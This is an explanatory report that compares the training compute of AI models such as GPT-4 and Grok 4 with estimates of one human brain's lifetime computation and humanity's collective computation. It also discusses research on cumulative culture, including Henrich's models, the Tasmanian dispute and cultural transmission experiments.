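# Cumulative human knowledge and the comparison between AI models and single human brains

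## What is being compared when a model is set against one human brain?

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence often compare the computation used to train an AI model with the computation a human brain performs while a child grows into an adult. If the amounts are close, they reason, computers already have the raw processing power needed to learn as a person does. This compares one model with one brain, but people don't learn alone. Other people first worked out nearly everything that an engineer or a nurse knows. This inheritance is called cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. People disagree about whether it belongs in the comparison and, if so, on which side.

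### Training a model

A language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a very large mathematical function. Whatever it learns is stored in its parameters, adjustable numbers that developers first set to random values. They then split text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

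In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages, developers reward the model for reaching certain goals, such as a correct answer to a hard problem. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as for Grok 3. So a model's total training computation includes both learning from human records, mostly in pretraining, and something closer to practice.

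A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s is a speed, measured in operations per second. Forecasters watch training compute because, as Our World in Data explains, much of the recent improvement in AI came simply from scaling, using more computation, larger datasets and bigger models.

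As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by six and by 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

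This calculation is possible for few of the largest models because developers often keep the numbers private (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). When Epoch AI lacks parameter and token counts, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. When it lacks those figures too, it estimates the computation from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

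### One brain for thirty years

A brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so comparing it with a model requires converting its processing into an equivalent number of floating-point operations. The usual conversion comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform any cognitive task the brain can, assuming it already had the right software.

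He put most weight on a count that starts from cells. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined at 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Carlsmith thought it most plausible that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses every second. He then allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model what each signal does to the neuron that receives it:

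- low end: 10^13 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high end: 10^15 signals per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

A separate estimate for the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. Learning, which changes the synapses over time, was a large source of uncertainty, though Carlsmith thought that various models of it would also fit within the range. His best guess was that the brain's slower chemical signals and its cells other than neurons may matter to how it works without adding much to the computation required.

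His other methods gave a wider range of estimates. Scaling up from artificial networks that predict the firing of cells in the retina gave 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also calculated that an idealised computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Considering all the methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

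To turn a speed into a total, multiply by time. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, near enough to 10^9:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) sets out this calculation, known as the lifetime estimate, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had used as one of several yardsticks in a draft report on AI timelines. A brain learns while it runs, with no separate training stage, and Carlsmith's figure already includes the computation used for learning, so running the brain for thirty years counts as training it. The choice of thirty years hardly matters, because halving the period only halves the total. Byrnes thinks thirty years is far too long, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

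Estimates of the brain's speed vary widely. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough, partly because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could run it directly instead of imitating neurons one by one. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. Much of that spread depends on how finely an author wants to simulate the brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for example, give 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for three levels of detail.

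The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computing would be enough to match the brain, not of how much the brain "really does". The true minimum could be a good deal lower. Carlsmith explains the distinction by comparing it to bridges. If the only bridge you know is made of steel and you want to build one out of bricks, you can work out how many bricks would be enough. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to has no clear answer until you say what you want to know.

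### The models beside it

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the figure low-precision. It estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, and lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

The Grok 4 figure corresponds to 246 million hours of work by H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or 28,000 years for a single chip, at a cost of $490 million. Epoch AI cautions that the figure relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Dividing the total computation by the hours gives about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a little more than half of Carlsmith's central figure for one brain.

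GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, probably needed more computation than the largest known training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations for it, or just under 10^27, against 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018. Parekh does not explain how the Times reached this figure, but it is plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If 100,000 chips ran for 100 days, each would have to sustain about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s to reach 10^27 calculations. That is roughly twice the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4's older-generation chips.

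The table divides each model's training compute by one human lifetime, at the middle and at both ends of Carlsmith's range.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes, if one is 10^22 | Lifetimes, if one is 10^24 | Lifetimes, if one is 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,100 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | just under 10^27 | nearly 100,000 | nearly 1,000 | nearly 10 |

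GPT-4's training compute was about twenty times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, using Carlsmith's central estimate, but less than one lifetime's worth at the top of his range. Grok 4's training compute exceeds a lifetime's worth anywhere in that range, but falls far short at the highest figure AI Impacts lists, which would make a lifetime 10^37 FLOP. Anyone who claims that models have overtaken the brain is therefore also taking a side in an unsettled argument in neuroscience.

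Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the uncertainty in Carlsmith's range amounts to less than six years of growth. The growth is uneven, though. Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, whereas the earlier trend implied 10^27 FLOP.

A person takes thirty years to perform a lifetime's computation, and nobody can speed this up. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete that many runs in a month. On the central estimate, those runs equal more than 400 human lifetimes of computation.

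### Two claims

The lifetime estimate covers one person's learning from birth. It leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain and everything other people have learned. The argument about cumulative culture starts from the second omission.

1. One brain's compute understates what produced human ability. A person's skills rest on what billions of other people learned and passed on, so a proper count must include everyone's learning.
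2. A model trained on humanity's records receives that learning too, and receives more of it than any person does.

Someone who accepts Claim 1 would replace the 10^24 FLOP on the human side with collective compute, the far larger estimated total computation of all human brains over a stated period. Those who argue for Claim 2 would keep the 10^24 figure and point to what is in the training data.

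These two answers are compatible because they concern different kinds of effort. Discovery effort is what it took to find a piece of knowledge for the first time, including failed attempts. Acquisition effort is what it takes a new learner to absorb that knowledge once somebody has found and expressed it.

John Napier, for example, spent about twenty years on the first table of logarithms, which he published in 1614. At 10^15 FLOP/s, his brain performed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. Much of this went on sleeping, eating and running his estates, but the figure leaves out all the earlier mathematics he relied on. During ten hours of lessons on what logarithms are and how to use them, a pupil's brain performs 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times less.

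By the six-FLOP rule, a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP to learn from a 1,000-token passage on logarithms, which is as much computation as a brain performs in two and a half seconds. The model would almost certainly need more than one passage. How many it needs depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner requires to reach a given level of skill. But it could train on about 15,000 such passages before using as much computation as the pupil.

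Both claims can be true of this case. Napier's twenty years of work went into producing what the pupil now knows, and counting only the pupil's ten hours leaves them out, which is the point of Claim 1. But the effort needed to discover something is a poor guide to the effort needed to learn it later. Like the pupil, the model never had to repeat those twenty years, and its training data may cover logarithms along with many subjects the pupil will never study, which is the point of Claim 2.

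The 10^24 FLOP figure is for a brain that grew up among parents, teachers and books, and it includes the computation used to learn everything the person knows by age thirty. It is therefore an upper limit on the computation one person used to acquire that knowledge. The pretraining part of a model's compute is also used to acquire knowledge. Neither number includes the work humanity did to discover things in the first place.

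Which estimate a forecaster needs depends on the machine. A machine that had to rebuild human knowledge without records would have to do something like the work of discovering it, while one that only had to master what people have already written down would have to do the work of acquiring it. A machine that learned the existing record and then did new research would have to do some of both.

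## How much computation has humanity as a whole spent on learning?

A rough estimate of humanity's collective compute is the product of three numbers: how many human brains there are, how long they run and how fast one brain computes. The first two come from demographers and the third from Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. None of them multiplied these numbers together, so the FLOP totals below are this report's own calculations from their figures.

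### Everyone alive now

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 8.3 billion for the same month. The difference is too small to matter. At the central estimate for one brain:

8.2 × 10^9 brains × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which humanity performs in 61 seconds. Training GPT-6 Astra reportedly took just under 10^27 FLOP, which humanity performs in about two minutes. Humanity performs 2.6 × 10^32 FLOP a year, enough for half a million training runs the size of Grok 4's.

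These times depend heavily on how fast one brain computes. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, humanity would need an hour and forty minutes to match Grok 4's training run, and at 10^17 it would need 0.6 seconds. Carlsmith found the arguments for a number below that range more convincing than those for one above it, so if the range is wrong, the collective totals are probably too high.

### Everyone who has ever lived

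The best-known count of past humans is the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* The bureau, a demographic research organisation, estimates that there were about 117 billion births up to 2022. Births since then would add less than one percent.

No demographic data exist for more than 99% of the time humans have been around. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, takes rough population figures for later dates and assumes steady growth in between. It then applies a birth rate of 80 births a year per 1,000 people until 1 CE, and lowers the rate in stages to 17 by 2022. Almost half of the 117 billion births fall before 1 CE, when evidence is scarcest, and PRB suspects that it has undercounted them. At least one row of its table is too low, the one that lists 1.1 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE. At 80 births a year per 1,000 people, even a population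 of two million would have had 6.7 billion children in those 42,000 years. Correcting the row would add less than a tenth to the total.

To get from births to computation, you also need to know how long people lived. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, a background paper for *What We Owe the Future*, multiplied PRB's estimate of births in each period by an estimate of life expectancy at the time. They used 35.5 years for early hunter-gatherers, 28 for the first twelve centuries CE and 71 for the 2010s. This gave 3.7 trillion years of human life, or about 31 years per birth, including the years people now alive can still expect to live. PRB estimates that life expectancy averaged only about ten years for most of history. Fabiano and Clare call the lifespans in PRB's model implausibly low, but calculate that using them would reduce the total to 2.5 trillion years.

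The 3.7 trillion figure is probably too high, because Fabiano and Clare assumed longer lives than PRB did but kept PRB's number of births. With 80 births a year per 1,000 people, a population stays level only if people live 12.5 years on average. If they lived two or three times as long, far fewer births would keep the population the same size. Fabiano and Clare's total for 8000 BCE to 1 CE is 1.2 trillion years of life, which would require an average population of 150 million. PRB's figures for the same period, with steady growth from 5 million to 300 million, imply an average of 72 million.

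A simpler method adds up the number of people alive in each year, without using births or lifespans. Doing this with PRB's population figures gives about 2.1 trillion years of human life by 2026. The blogger eukaryote did a similar calculation starting in 50,000 BCE, and one reader of the post gave the total as 1.65 trillion.

| Count of human life | Years (trillion) | FLOP, at 10^13 per second | FLOP, at 10^15 per second | FLOP, at 10^17 per second |
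|---|---|---|---|---|
| eukaryote's post, from 50,000 BCE | 1.65 | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^36 |
| PRB's populations, added year by year | 2.1 | 7 × 10^32 | 7 × 10^34 | 7 × 10^36 |
| Fabiano and Clare, with PRB's lifespans | 2.5 | 8 × 10^32 | 8 × 10^34 | 8 × 10^36 |
| Fabiano and Clare, with their own lifespans | 3.7 | 1.2 × 10^33 | 1.2 × 10^35 | 1.2 × 10^37 |

Everyone who has ever lived has together performed about 10^35 FLOP, or 200 million times Grok 4's training compute. The demographers' disagreement changes this estimate by a factor of about two, while the uncertainty about the brain's speed changes it by a factor of 10,000. Comparing humanity with one person instead of a machine removes the second uncertainty, because the brain's speed cancels out. Humans have lived the equivalent of roughly 70 billion thirty-year lives.

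### What people did with their time

The 10^35 FLOP include all the computation brains do, whether people are proving theorems, watching television or sleeping. Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The global human day* how the world's population divides up its 24 hours. According to a summary by NewRetirement, the average person spends 4.6 hours a day on passive leisure and socialising, 1.6 hours on meals and 1.1 hours on schooling and research combined.

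So schooling and research take up less than 5% of humanity's time, and most of that must be schooling. Higher education alone had 269 million students in 2024, according to The PIE News' *Global HE enrolment reaches 269 million as student mobility triples* (2026), and many more children are in school. People also learn outside the classroom, as when toddlers learn to talk or apprentices learn to weld, but almost everything they learn this way is something other people already know.

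In the past, a lot of learning was also lost when the learner died young. In the hunter-gatherer data that Fabiano and Clare used, only 60% of children lived to the age of fifteen. The others had learned to walk and speak, and the computation their brains did counts towards the total, but few of them can have taught anyone much.

An estimate of how much of humanity's computation goes into finding new things can start with the number of researchers. UNESCO collects these counts, and Our World in Data republishes them. They cover professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, products or methods, including people who manage such projects and graduate students who work on them. The counts are in full-time equivalents, so someone who does research half the time counts as half a researcher.

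A looser count gives an upper limit on the share of humanity's computation that goes to organised research. DevelopmentAid's *Research and innovation workforce keeps expanding across the OECD* reports that research and development staff, a category that normally includes technicians and support workers, make up almost 1.6% of employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If 1.6% of everyone on Earth did research for 40 hours a week, 131 million people would be working for about a quarter of the hours in a week. They would use 0.4% of humanity's computation, or 10^30 FLOP a year. The true share must be lower, because billions of people have no job and poorer countries employ fewer researchers.

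Organised research is also recent. eukaryote repeats a claim from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that 90% of all the PhDs who have ever lived are alive today. One reader objected that PhDs are a poor measure of science, since many people with doctorates do no research and Francis Bacon never had one. But if the 90% is even roughly right for researchers in general, forty years at the upper limit of 10^30 FLOP a year should more than cover the work of the living, and the dead add about a ninth. The total is then about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, which is less than a two-thousandth of all the computation human brains have ever done, but nearly 100,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

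People also discovered a great deal before anyone paid them to. Farmers bred wheat and potters worked out glazes, and nobody recorded how long they spent on failed attempts. If everyone who ever lived had spent 1% of their time on such experiments, the total would be 10^33 FLOP, more than twenty times the figure for organised research. The 1% is only an illustration, since no historical record could establish the real share.

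### Finding calculus and learning it

The computation that goes into one piece of knowledge is easier to estimate. Its discovery cost is the FLOP used to discover it, including failed attempts, and its acquisition cost is the FLOP used to learn it afterwards.

One example is calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and areas under curves. Archimedes found the areas of some curved shapes in the third century BCE. Mathematicians such as Cavalieri and Fermat took up these problems again in the 1630s. Later that century, Newton and Leibniz independently turned separate tricks into a general method. A student today learns the basics in about a year.

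If the calculus course takes 300 hours, including homework, the student's brain performs about 10^21 FLOP during it. Suppose that fifty mathematicians worked on discovering calculus between 1630 and 1690, for 20,000 hours each. Their million hours would come to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3,300 times the student's total. The number of mathematicians and their hours are assumptions, not historical findings. A reader of eukaryote's post guessed, on gut instinct, that inventing calculus was about a thousand times harder than learning it from a good textbook. That factor would mean 300,000 hours of work, or fifteen such mathematicians.

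The estimate is much larger if you count more people. About 500 million people were alive in the middle of the seventeenth century. Between 1630 and 1690 they lived a combined 30 billion years or so, and their brains performed about 10^33 FLOP. If all of this computation counts toward discovering calculus, then discovering it took nearly a trillion times as much computation as learning it takes.

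There is a case for counting at least some of these people. Newton depended on others to grow his food. More importantly, nobody could have known in advance which child would discover calculus, and a larger population has more chances of producing someone who does. The lives of people who might have discovered it but didn't are a little like failed attempts at the discovery.

But most of the 500 million people never worked on calculus. A machine built to rediscover it would not have to simulate the farmers who fed the mathematicians, because the machine runs on electricity, which its owners pay for separately. Humanity's collective computation equals the computation needed to discover human knowledge only if every moment of every life was part of the search, and that assumption is much too broad for a forecast about machines.

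The short time it takes to learn calculus also needs some explaining. Another reader of the same post doubted that even bright students understand calculus half as well as Newton did, and argued that they mostly learn techniques that mathematicians took a long time to develop. Later teachers and textbook writers also found easier ways to explain the subject. Without their work, a student would need far more than 300 hours.

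Humanity discovered calculus once, or twice if Newton and Leibniz count separately, but every student has to learn it again. On the assumptions above, 3,300 students use as much computation to learn calculus as its discovery took. If one in ten of the world's 269 million students in higher education took the course once, they would use about 8,000 times as much as the discovery. Humanity has almost certainly used far more computation to relearn calculus than to discover it, and the same must be true of reading, arithmetic and anything else that schools teach to nearly everyone.

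### Counting data instead of computation

Jacob Cannell, who forecasts AI progress by comparing brains with artificial networks, made a similar comparison using bits of data. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about 10^7 bits per second after the retina compresses the image, or about 10^16 bits per person over thirty years. He estimates about 10^27 bits for human civilization as a whole.

Cannell doesn't show how he got the larger number, 10^27 bits, but it equals 10^16 bits for each of 10^11 people. He describes it as everything humanity has ever thought, experienced or imagined and then recorded. The number is plausible only if it also includes unrecorded experience, since people never wrote down most of what they saw.

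The estimate of 10^27 bits is a generous measure of human experience. The lifetime figure behind it assumes that the eyes send data at full rate day and night for thirty years. The total also counts repetition as new. A shepherd's ten-thousandth look at the same hillside adds as many bits as the first, and an eclipse watched by a thousand people counts a thousand times. The amount of distinct knowledge in human experience must be far smaller, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

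Cannell argues that other animals learn only from their own lives, while humans also learn from their ancestors' experience, which language passes on in highly compressed form. He concludes that the data available to a human brain grows with the population. The compression has to be severe, because he estimates that a person takes in only about 3 billion words by the age of thirty, counting speech, reading and inner monologue. He converts this to 6 × 10^10 bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of what comes in through the eyes. Pictures and demonstrations carry knowledge too, but a person's time for learning does not grow when the population doubles. A larger population therefore helps a learner only if someone picks out what is worth knowing and finds a short way to say it.

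### Where the collective total applies

The figure of 10^35 FLOP is most useful for thinking about a machine that has to start from nothing. This much computation by human brains was enough to get from the first stone-age bands to modern science. Most of it was used for other things, so a more focused search might need far less. But the total doesn't include the evolution that had already shaped human brains, or the real world that people could experiment in. A machine starting over would need access to the real world or a good simulation of it.

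The total is a poor guide to how much computation the next discovery will take. Dividing 10^35 FLOP by the number of things people know would give an average over all of history, including every hour of sleep, whereas a new discovery builds on what people have already found.

The collective total doesn't measure how much computation a learner needs to master what people already know. The estimate for one lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, is a hundred-billionth of that total.

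Equal amounts of computation can also have very different results. In the minute it takes humanity to match the computation in Grok 4's training run, the world's 8.2 billion people live a combined 15,600 years or so, about the same as 520 people living from birth to age thirty. Those 520 people would learn to speak, read and do a job, but no child learns to read in a single minute, because each brain has only sixty seconds to learn.

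## How much of one person's ability comes from other people?

Claim 1 holds only if people owe much of their ability to others. If a clever adult could work out most useful knowledge alone, one brain's computation would be a fair measure of what human ability requires, and there would be no need to count the total computation of many brains.

An 1854 expedition suggests how badly capable adults can do without local knowledge. Lieutenant Isaac Strain and his party, 27 Americans in all, ignored the advice of the indigenous Cuna and set off across Panama to look for a canal route. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023) recounts that they soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they could not make another, though the Cuna routinely made hooks, spears and canoes. They ate poisonous plants and animals, and palm nuts whose acid damaged their teeth.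 Six had died by the time a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the others.

The story suggests that intelligence cannot quickly replace what local people have learned over centuries, though it is weak as an experiment. The men were hungry and had little time to try things out, and they already had a culture of their own, which had prepared them for other places.

### How knowledge builds up

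According to Henrich, cumulative culture grows because each generation learns part of what the last one knew, adds to it by recombining and filtering ideas, and passes on a larger and more useful body of knowledge. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) compares a society to a brain and its members to neurons. Under this "collective brain" hypothesis, inventions arise from people learning from one another and don't require a genius, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron.

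The process starts with copying, and people copy even steps whose purpose they don't know. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked cooks why they added ash, the cooks said it was just their custom. A cook who left out the ash because she couldn't explain it could have given her family pellagra.

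Children and adults are also selective about whom they copy. They look for signs of skill and success, and they notice whom others already watch and respect. Good methods therefore tend to spread further than bad ones.

A learner who watches several people can also combine their methods. Muthukrishna and Henrich think many discoveries come from such recombination, which would explain why two people so often make the same discovery at about the same time. Darwin and Wallace, who each arrived at the theory of natural selection, had both read Thomas Malthus and travelled among island chains. At least 22 people had made incandescent lightbulbs before Edison and Swan. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they hand-picked these cases and know of no systematic analysis of a random set of inventions.

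Teaching matters most for difficult skills. When volunteers learned to tie knots, contact with an experienced partner helped them only with the most complex knots. How much of the method a learner can see also matters. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), players combined resources to make new items. Those who saw the full recipe could easily reproduce an item, while those who saw only part had to infer the rest.

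In 2004 Henrich worked out why the number of people should matter too. Suppose everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Copying is imperfect, so most learners fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results vary, with a spread β, and occasionally someone does better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the more likely this is. Henrich assumed a particular bell-like curve for the results, called a Gumbel distribution. The skill of the group's best member then changes each generation, on average, by

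change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill stays level when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical shortfall is seven times the spread, the group needs about 600 learners to keep the skill. If it is eight times the spread, the group needs about 1,700. In a smaller group the skill declines until it is easy enough to keep.

Because of the logarithm, each additional person helps less. Going from a million people to eight billion multiplies collective compute by 8,000 but raises ln N only from 13.8 to 22.8. Real populations may benefit more from size than this, because larger ones can also maintain more skills at once. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite evidence that larger cities produce more patents per person. But inventors move to big cities, so part of that gain may come at the expense of other places.

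### Groups and chains in the laboratory

In 2013, evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched a video on how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net, the more complex tool. They then drew their own for 15 rounds, and the computer scored each design by how much food it would catch. After each round, players saw their groupmates' scores and had 40 seconds to study the steps for building a tool, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

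Most players started with worse tools than the ones in the video. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 matched or beat the video's examples. Groups of both sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of a larger group may level off quickly, at least in a game like this.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that Andersson and Read disputed only one of several results, the finding that larger groups were better at keeping the complex tool in use.

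Part of this dispute is about whether to measure the group's success or each person's. Suppose, for illustration, that each player has a 30% chance of sticking with nets. At least one player will then do so in 51% of groups of two and 99.7% of groups of sixteen, even though players in the larger groups are no better at making nets. Andersson and Read compared the larger groups with a baseline of this kind and found that they did worse. The group's result still matters, because a society keeps a skill as long as someone practises it, but it doesn't show that each person learns more in a larger group.

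Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), varied the number of teachers. Beginners learned an image-editing task from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, skill rose steadily with five teachers but did not improve with one. Learners favoured the most successful teacher but also took techniques from the next best. A second experiment began with trained experts, and skill fell faster and further when learners had fewer teachers.

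An experiment with 140 students in Lille provides the clearest evidence that people can improve something without understanding it better. The students worked in 28 chains of five, and each had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving weights along its four spokes. In half of the chains, each student after the first saw only the previous student's last two designs and their scores. In these chains, the wheel's average speed rose from 80% of the maximum for the first student to 95% for the fifth. After their attempts, the students took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The average score was 4.6 for the first students in the chains and 4.5 for the last.

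In the other 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory for the next student, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. For example, students who inherited a theory about how the weight was spread around the axle tended to ignore the wheel's centre of mass.

The experiment also shows how much a person can do without a predecessor. The first students reached 80% of the maximum with five attempts each. Students in all positions tended to put the wheel's centre of mass in a useful place rather than searching blindly. They may have learned this from handling similar objects or had an inborn feel for how things move. A wheel with four weights is also far simpler than a bow or a kayak, where one person's intuition would probably help less.

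### The Tasmanian dispute

Anthropologists want to know whether what happens in laboratory groups over an hour or so also happens to whole societies over thousands of years. The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the few thousand people living there made no bone tools and ate no scaled fish, although archaeologists have found bone points and fish bones in older layers of the island's sites.

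Henrich argued in 2004 that isolation left the Tasmanians with too few people to learn from, so their hardest skills declined, as his equation predicts. News reports have repeated this explanation. For example, History News Network's *Bigger groups mean complex cultures* attributes the losses to a shrinking population.

Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues rejected this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that models like Henrich's link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts the models' predictions. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) contains a similar objection, that the equation works as claimed only if some people are implausibly skilled. Its alternative is the risk hypothesis, that people make complicated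 tools where failing to get food would be dangerous, because of how well those tools work.

Studies comparing societies disagree on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, even after accounting for the risk of food shortages. Kline and Boyd found the same pattern among ten island populations in Oceania. But the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers, and a comparison of 34 hunter-gatherer societies found no such link.

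Henrich and several colleagues replied to Vaesen's group that the relevant number is how many people exchange ideas. Counting only one ethnic group can give the wrong number, because hunter-gatherers also visit and marry into neighbouring bands. This is a reasonable answer to the missing correlation, but it makes the theory harder to test because nobody recorded how often most of these groups met.

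Tasmania avoids that difficulty because the islanders had no neighbours to visit. But we can't tell from a tool's absence whether people forgot how to make it or stopped needing it. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish offered more food for less work. The case is a better illustration of Henrich's theory than a test of it, because it involves only one island and has several possible causes.

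Claim 1 doesn't depend on all of Henrich's theory, though. Vaesen's group questioned whether a population's size determines how complex its culture becomes. They did not suggest that a Tasmanian child, or anyone else, could have learned to live on the island without other people. If they are right, people still depend on culture, but a population's size is a poor measure of how much culture its members can learn from.

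### Reasoning and what it works on

Some psychologists give individual thinking much more credit. Muthukrishna and Henrich quote Steven Pinker's view that complex ideas arise when someone "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and produces something. On this account, humans evolved an unusual ability to reason about causes, which led to better tools. Other researchers emphasise technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another, which helps people develop and refine tools. Even Derex co-wrote *Beyond social learning* (2021) with Manvir Singh and others. The paper argues that the emphasis on social learning has drawn attention away from the other causes of cultural change.

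Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested how much what people already know contributes to innovation. They had 1,243 people play a version of Derex and Boyd's game for about ten minutes. Players started with six items and could discover up to 178 more by combining them. Half saw pictures of familiar things such as stones and branches, while the others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. About a third of the players worked alone, and the rest worked in groups of six whose members could look at one another's discoveries.

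Players who saw symbols did no better than a program that combined items at random, even though they could reason as well as anyone. Players each made about 50% more discoveries with familiar pictures than with symbols. Among those who saw pictures, players in groups made about 40% more discoveries than those working alone. These percentages come from converting the regression results into ratios.

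Familiar knowledge and social learning also reinforced each other. The more a group's members looked at one another's discoveries, the more the pictures increased the number of different items the group found. Yaman and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation, where populations with both found about twice as many items as populations with social learning alone. Copied recipes gave the simulated learners more examples of which items go together, which improved their next guesses. The effect did not appear in the average player's own score, because a player can copy a recipe without understanding it.

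The symbols left players with very little to reason about. Someone who knows that stones can cut and branches can serve as handles can guess that the two might make an axe, but nobody could guess that from two meaningless shapes. So the experiment shows that people need some knowledge to reason from, but it doesn't show that reasoning contributes little. The knowledge that guided the players was also partly cultural, since other people had taught them much of what they knew about tools. It wasn't a theory of causes either, since people can know that fire heats things without knowing why.

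*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studied 14 years of competitions in which entrants could build on one another's code. Successful small changes to the current best entry outnumbered successful large leaps by 16 to 1. Each entry borrowed from only a few others, but repeated copying combined ideas from many people. Programmers presumably understand most of the code they change, so entrants probably combined their own reasoning with copying at nearly every step.

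The rare leaps are harder to explain. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a partial grasp of causes can produce small improvements, while large leaps usually come from luck and from recombining existing ideas. Counting the programmers' tweaks and leaps can't test this explanation, because the count doesn't show what they were thinking. People who know what to look for are also more likely to benefit from luck. Charles Goodyear discovered how to toughen rubber when some accidentally touched a hot stove, but he already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber.

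### Abstractions stored in language

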